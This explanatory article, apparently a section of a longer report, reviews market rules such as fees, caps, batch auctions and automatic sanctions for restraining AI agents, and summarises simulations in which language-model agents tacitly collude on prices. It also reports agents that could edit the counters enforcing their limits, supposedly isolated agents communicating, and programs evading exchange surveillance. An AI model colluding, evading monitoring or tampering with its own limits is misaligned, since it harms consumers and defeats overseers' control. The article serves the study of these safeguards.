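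Munday also points out that payment systems are built on the assumption that the same input produces the same result, while an agent may word a request differently each time or retry it unexpectedly. An agent that retries a $40 payment three times because a website is slow could use up its daily allowance, or trigger an alert, without doing anything wrong. If it were suspended as a result, it also couldn't pay the electricity bill.

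Payment limits are best suited to harms that require spending or that produce income somebody has to collect. Denton's claim that agents without access to money can't act at a meaningful scale seems too strong. The reseller booked 100 tables for free, flooding arXiv with papers doesn't require a payment, and an agent could steal computing power instead of buying it.

### Where the analogy fails

Friction works because small charges on repeated actions add up. Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders, so even a small cost per order could have mattered. But some harms need only one action. Suppose an agent that answers customers' questions can also read a company's records, and a criminal would pay $100,000 for them. If the agent could send the records in one upload, the fee per upload would have to exceed $100,000 to make the theft unprofitable, and no honest user could pay that to send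 a file.

A waiting period helps only if somebody can recognise the harmful act during the wait. The owner of a bank account can usually tell whether a $50,000 transfer is genuine. For an upload, somebody would have to inspect the file and decide whether it should leave the company. That may be worth doing, but it requires judging content, which friction rules are designed to avoid.

Fees also depend on the agent caring about the cost. Byrd's learning agent did, because its reward included a charge for each message. An agent that a customer has told to get a table at any price might pay the $7 fee 100 times, and the customer would find out when the bill came. Caps and waiting periods don't depend on what an agent values, so they are safer choices for agents whose goals are unclear.

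An exchange can impose a rule on every order it receives, but agents on the open internet can go elsewhere. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared systems whose members agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can apply any constraint in the table to its own agents, and the members of a shared marketplace can agree on one. In an open environment, if 1,000 websites each allowed an agent five free messages a day, it could send a total of 5,000, even if every site identified it correctly.

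Financial markets have a milder version of this problem. Orders can move to an exchange with looser rules, but after the crash of May 2010, US regulators could impose trading pauses on every exchange because they had authority over all of them. Nobody has similar authority over every website an agent can use.

Finally, a trader on an exchange can send orders but normally can't change the software that matches them. AI agents that write code and operate computers may be able to change the systems around them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

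This problem affects every rule in the table. It also affects the proofs that Inverso and colleagues propose, which hold only while agents act through the rules in the model. If the restaurant website counts bookings in a file that an agent can edit, the agent can reset its own total to zero. The site would have to keep its counters, clocks and deposit records on computers that the agents can't change, and check that the agents haven't broken in.

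## Experiments with AI agents under changed rules

Researchers have tested only a few of these constraints on AI agents, and only in simulated markets. The most useful experiments keep the agents the same and change the rules, the payoffs or the participants, so any difference in the results comes from that change.

### Batch clearing in a prediction market

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, tested batch auctions in a simulated prediction market. They pre-registered the simulation, which means they wrote down their hypotheses and measures before running it. Each contract pays out if a particular dataset comes out by day 12. News about the dataset arrives at random, a monitor finds some of it, and other outlets repeat it. Thirty people trade the contracts:

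- Ten use strong agents, which discount repeated news and correctly combine the rest with what their owner knows privately.
- Ten use weak agents, which count repeated news as fresh evidence and misread some of it.
- Ten are slow traders, who have only their private information and trade in 30 percent of the time steps.

Under continuous trading, the agents act before the slow traders in each step. Under batch clearing, all orders in a step trade at one price. The market earns points when final prices predict the outcomes better than the starting estimates did. For example, if a contract on the dataset's release starts at 50 cents and ends at 80, and the dataset is released, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, which adds 0.21 points. The market loses half a point for each contract that pays out on the wrong outcome.

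Chen and colleagues compared the two rules in 40 "worlds" (randomly generated sets of contracts, news and traders) that they had not used to tune the design. Batch clearing raised the slow traders' average profit from −3.4 to +9.2 and the market's score from 2.53 to 4.69. In worlds without slow traders, batch clearing made no difference.

This result depends on the assumption that agents always act first under continuous trading. The search for the best design also rejected any option that left slow traders with an average profit below −2, so it favoured rules that protect them.

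### The same rule with Claude agents

For six worlds, the researchers replaced the formulas that read the news with Claude Sonnet as the strong reader and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weak one. The models read news items about 180 contracts and gave a probability for each contract on each of the 12 days. The simulation then traded on those probabilities.

Batch clearing raised the market's score in all six worlds, by 1.09 points on average. But it no longer protected the slow traders, whose average profit fell by 0.83, give or take 0.63.

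Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' more moderate beliefs. Suppose a contract is worth 80 cents and its price starts at 50. The stylised agents react strongly to good news and push the price to 85 before a slow trader can buy, so the slow trader loses 5 cents. In a batch auction where everyone trades at a single price of 70, the slow trader would gain 10 cents. Agents with more moderate beliefs might only push the price to 60. The slow trader then gains 20 cents under continuous trading, which leaves little for a batch auction to correct.

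This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. A further experiment could test it by making the stylised agents' beliefs more moderate and changing nothing else. Six worlds are also too few to be confident that batching made slow traders worse off rather than having little effect on them.

The researchers collected each model's probabilities once and reused them under both rules, so random variation in the models' answers can't affect the comparison. But this also means the models had no information about which rule applied and could not change their strategy in response.

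### Paying for every report

The same simulation also tested the reverse of a message fee by paying the monitor for every report it posted. The monitor then posted repeated news as well as new evidence, and the people who decided how contracts should pay out had to spend time on the repeats. There were 2.22 wrongly settled contracts per world, compared with 0.80 when the monitor was paid only for new evidence.

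Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows largely from their assumptions, because their formula subtracts the time spent on repeats from the time available for review. Paying only for new evidence improved the market's overall score by just 0.09 points. Avoiding 1.4 wrong settlements should have added about 0.7 points, so the gain in price accuracy must have shrunk by about 0.6.

Repeated news hardly changed the average forecasting error of the Claude Haiku agents (0.151 without repeats and 0.150 with them). This contradicts the assumption, used for the stylised weak agents, that weak agents treat repeats as new evidence.

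### Published rules with automatic sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic sanctions could stop firms run by language models from dividing a market between them. Two firms make the same two products. The first can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the second has the opposite costs. In each round they choose how much of each product to make, without communicating.

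In the earlier study that the researchers set out to replicate, each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold. With that formula, the firms earn more if each makes only its cheaper product:

| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product sold | 73 | 60 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70.00 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, a program enforced a published set of rules. The program checked the quantities for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product or both firms changing output together. It first warned the firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and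 could finally suspend it. Firms that went back to making both products could regain good standing.

A fine deters collusion if the chance of being fined, multiplied by the size of the fine, exceeds the gain. In the example above, each firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market. A 35 percent fine on $1,800 is $630, so it works if the chance of detection is at least 57 percent. With a 75 percent fine, a detection chance of about 26 percent is enough.

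| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Sanctions reduced the average collusion level in all six combinations of models. The prohibition lowered the average for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

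The threat of sanctions alone was rarely enough. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so most firms changed their behaviour only after a warning or a fine.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. In every round, firms under sanctions received a notice with their current status, and firms in trouble also received advice to diversify. A fairer comparison would give firms the same notices without the fines. The researchers also measured collusion with the same kinds of statistics that triggered sanctions, so a firm could improve its score by making a little of both products while keeping total output low. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

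Like a friction rule, these sanctions apply automatically and don't depend on the agents' reasoning, but unlike one, they apply only after the program has identified a pattern as collusion. Somebody therefore has to define collusion in advance, and a firm that specialises because it is much better at making one product could be fined unfairly. A pure friction, such as a fee for changing output, would avoid this problem but do little here, because firms that have divided a market can keep producing the same quantities.

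### Penalties that agents don't know about

An experiment suggests that a hidden penalty can change agents' behaviour just by lowering their profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the pricing game from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

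| Condition | Average price | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The penalty grew with the chance of detection and the amount each firm had overcharged so far. If the chance was 10 percent and a firm had overcharged by $40 in total, it lost $4 of that round's profit. The agents saw only the lower profit, and Garra found no clear evidence in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator.

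The third seller chose prices at random around the old competitive price of $1.47. This extra competition lowered the competitive price to $1.38, and the two agents charged less than that.

The evidence is preliminary, because each condition had only seven runs. The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the interventions. In these results, agents were told to avoid undermining profitability. When they were instead told that lower prices usually increase sales, they charged slightly less than the competitive price without any intervention. The hidden penalty would also be hard to use in practice, because the regulator has to know the competitive price.

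*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tested a deposit that agents lose if somebody catches them colluding. Without the deposit, collusion was always the more profitable choice, and every agent colluded. With a large enough deposit, the collusion rate was close to zero in most scenarios. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the agents responded to their payoffs. The deposit also depends on somebody detecting and reporting collusion, while the restaurant's booking deposit requires only a record of who arrived.

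### Earlier experiments with auctions and online platforms

Economists had already shown that market rules affect whether simpler learning algorithms collude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learning programs bid in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, and second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The programs settled on lower bids in the first-price auction.

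Suppose two programs both value an item at $10 and have settled on bids of $2. Each wins half the time, for an average profit of $4. One of them now tries a higher bid at random:

| New bid | Profit in a first-price auction | Profit in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | $8 |
| $5 | $5 | $8 |
| $7 | $3 | $8 |
| $9 | $1 | $8 |

In the second-price auction, every higher bid does better than the low one, so a program that experiments soon learns to abandon the low bid. In the first-price auction, only higher bids below $6 do better, and the program may try $7 or $9 first and conclude that bidding more is a mistake.

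According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that telling bidders the winning bid after each auction made first-price auctions more competitive. But whether disclosure helps depends on what agents can do with the information. South Korea's stock exchange, for example, reduced spoofing by hiding some information about waiting orders.

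However, these results may apply only to Q-learning. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms work differently, because they spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Fish and colleagues later extended the first-price experiment to language models, but they focused on that one format, so their experiment doesn't show whether changing it would affect language models too.

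Online platforms can also influence prices by choosing which sellers customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that platform rules affect whether algorithms collude. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the platform learns such a rule by trial and reward. Two Q-learning sellers post prices, and the platform sets a ceiling that depends on both. It displays only sellers priced at or below the ceiling, so a seller that charges more sells nothing.

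This can lower prices, but it gives customers less choice. The platform also doesn't know the sellers' costs. A rule that hides everyone who charges more than $1.60 works when the product costs $1 to supply. If the cost rises to $1.70, honest sellers can't appear without making a loss.

### Changing who takes part

Garra's third seller lowered prices by joining the market. In theory, one existing seller can have a similar effect by changing its strategy, according to *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025). In the paper's model, *N* sellers repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 1. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and the competitive price is close to 0. The sellers use AI agents whose strategies are in equilibrium, meaning no seller can gain much by changing its own. These strategies can keep the price as high as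 1.

One seller then replaces its agent with a person who uses a "no-regret" strategy. In the long run, such a strategy earns nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. If the seller previously earned no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most:

(ln *N* + 1) / *N*

| Number of sellers | Highest possible average price after the switch |
|---|---|
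| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

A no-regret strategy always captures a substantial share of the money in the market, however many competitors there are. With ten sellers, a seller with the median profit earned at most 0.2 per round, since at least half of the sellers earned as much as it did or more, and their combined profit is at most 1. Switching to a no-regret strategy can't have raised its profit by much, because the original strategies were in equilibrium. Its profit after the switch is therefore small but still a substantial share of the market's money, so the total must be small and the price must be low.

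In another example from the paper, the price falls to roughly 1/*N*. Ten agents charge 1 until somebody undercuts them, and 0.1 from then on. While the price is high, each earns 0.1 per round. A seller that undercuts makes a large profit once, but can then earn no more than about 0.1 per round. Undercutting therefore brings the seller no lasting gain, but customers pay 90 percent less.

This result describes what happens after a seller switches, but it gives sellers no reason to switch. It also assumes that the other agents keep their original strategies. When Collina and colleagues let agents adapt to the seller that had switched, the price could stay high with any number of sellers. The protection may therefore disappear if the AI agents can recognise that they are competing with a person.

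Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, simulated a related change with language models. The simulated firms tacitly colluded by producing too little. Prices returned to the competitive level when the few largest firms had to choose the output that would have been most profitable given the market's recent behaviour, even though the smaller firms' agents were unchanged. However, a regulator would have to dictate the largest firms' strategy and check that they followed it, which is much more intrusive than a friction rule.

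### Friction rules and learning manipulators

No published experiment appears to add a minimum resting time, a message fee or a delay to a market and then measure how a learning manipulator responds. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues asked in 2015 which rules could discourage spoofing by a learning agent. Byrd came closer to such an experiment with the learner that could not place waiting orders. It lost money on only 5 percent of days.

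Nandi and colleagues ran the closest test of a milder limit, using two search programs to look for misleading patterns of orders. One program tried random patterns and kept the improvements, and the other used reinforcement learning. The simulated exchange could limit the total size of a trader's waiting orders on each side of the market. It could also block new orders from traders who had cancelled more than 90 percent of at least 20 recent orders.

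In almost every simulated market where these orders could move the price, the programs found patterns that benefited from the movement without triggering the exchange's surveillance rules. A cap at twice the usual quantity at the best price reduced that benefit by 37 to 44 percent, and a cap equal to the usual quantity reduced it by 59 to 67 percent. When only orders near the best price could move the market, the looser cap reduced the benefit by 0 to 24 percent.

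The looser cap had little effect on most honest traders, but the tighter one almost completely shut out a large honest market maker. The limit on cancellations also reduced that market maker's volume by about 9 percent. That limit applied to the search programs throughout, so the results don't show how much it restrained them.

This is weak evidence about deterrence, because most of the manipulative patterns lost money overall. They benefited from moving the price but lost more to the bid-ask spread on their real trades. An honest, patient market maker also benefited from the same price movements, in some cases more than any manipulative pattern did, so reducing that benefit does not necessarily reduce manipulation.

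A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could add a half-second resting time to Byrd's simulated market, retrain the learner from scratch, and compare the other traders' losses with and without the rule. The learner has to be retrained because, under the rule, it might stop spoofing, place its fake orders further from the best price, or find another strategy.

### What simulations can establish

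A simulation can run the same market twice, with the same news and random events, and change only one rule. The studies of Canada's message fee and Germany's noon rule lacked this comparison. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, only the trading rule could have caused the difference between −3.4 and +9.2.

Simple simulated traders are often good enough to test whether a market matches buyers with sellers. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which traders chose prices at random but could not trade at a loss. Their market captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as one with human traders. But simple traders are less useful for testing whether a rule protects people, since that depends on how the other traders behave. Batch clearing protected slow traders from the stylised agents but did not improve the slow traders' results when Claude read the news.

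The results also depend on what researchers measure. Batch clearing improved Chen and colleagues' score, which rewards accurate prices, but reduced total welfare in Aldridge's simulation, which counts waiting as a loss. These results are compatible, but neither shows how large the effect would be in a real market.

The experiments with sanctions and penalties had their rules in place from the first round, but a regulator usually changes the rules of a market that is already running. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) lets agents start to collude, saves the history, and then continues from the same point under different conditions. This method separates the effect of an intervention from differences in how the collusion began, and is a better test of whether a rule can break up existing collusion.

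A rule's failure in a simulation is usually clearer evidence than its success. If a simple search program can get around a limit, a more capable agent with the same options probably can too. But if a rule works, the agents may have been too weak to find a way around it. Many of these experiments used small or older models, and the Claude models in the batch-clearing test had no opportunity to look for a workaround.
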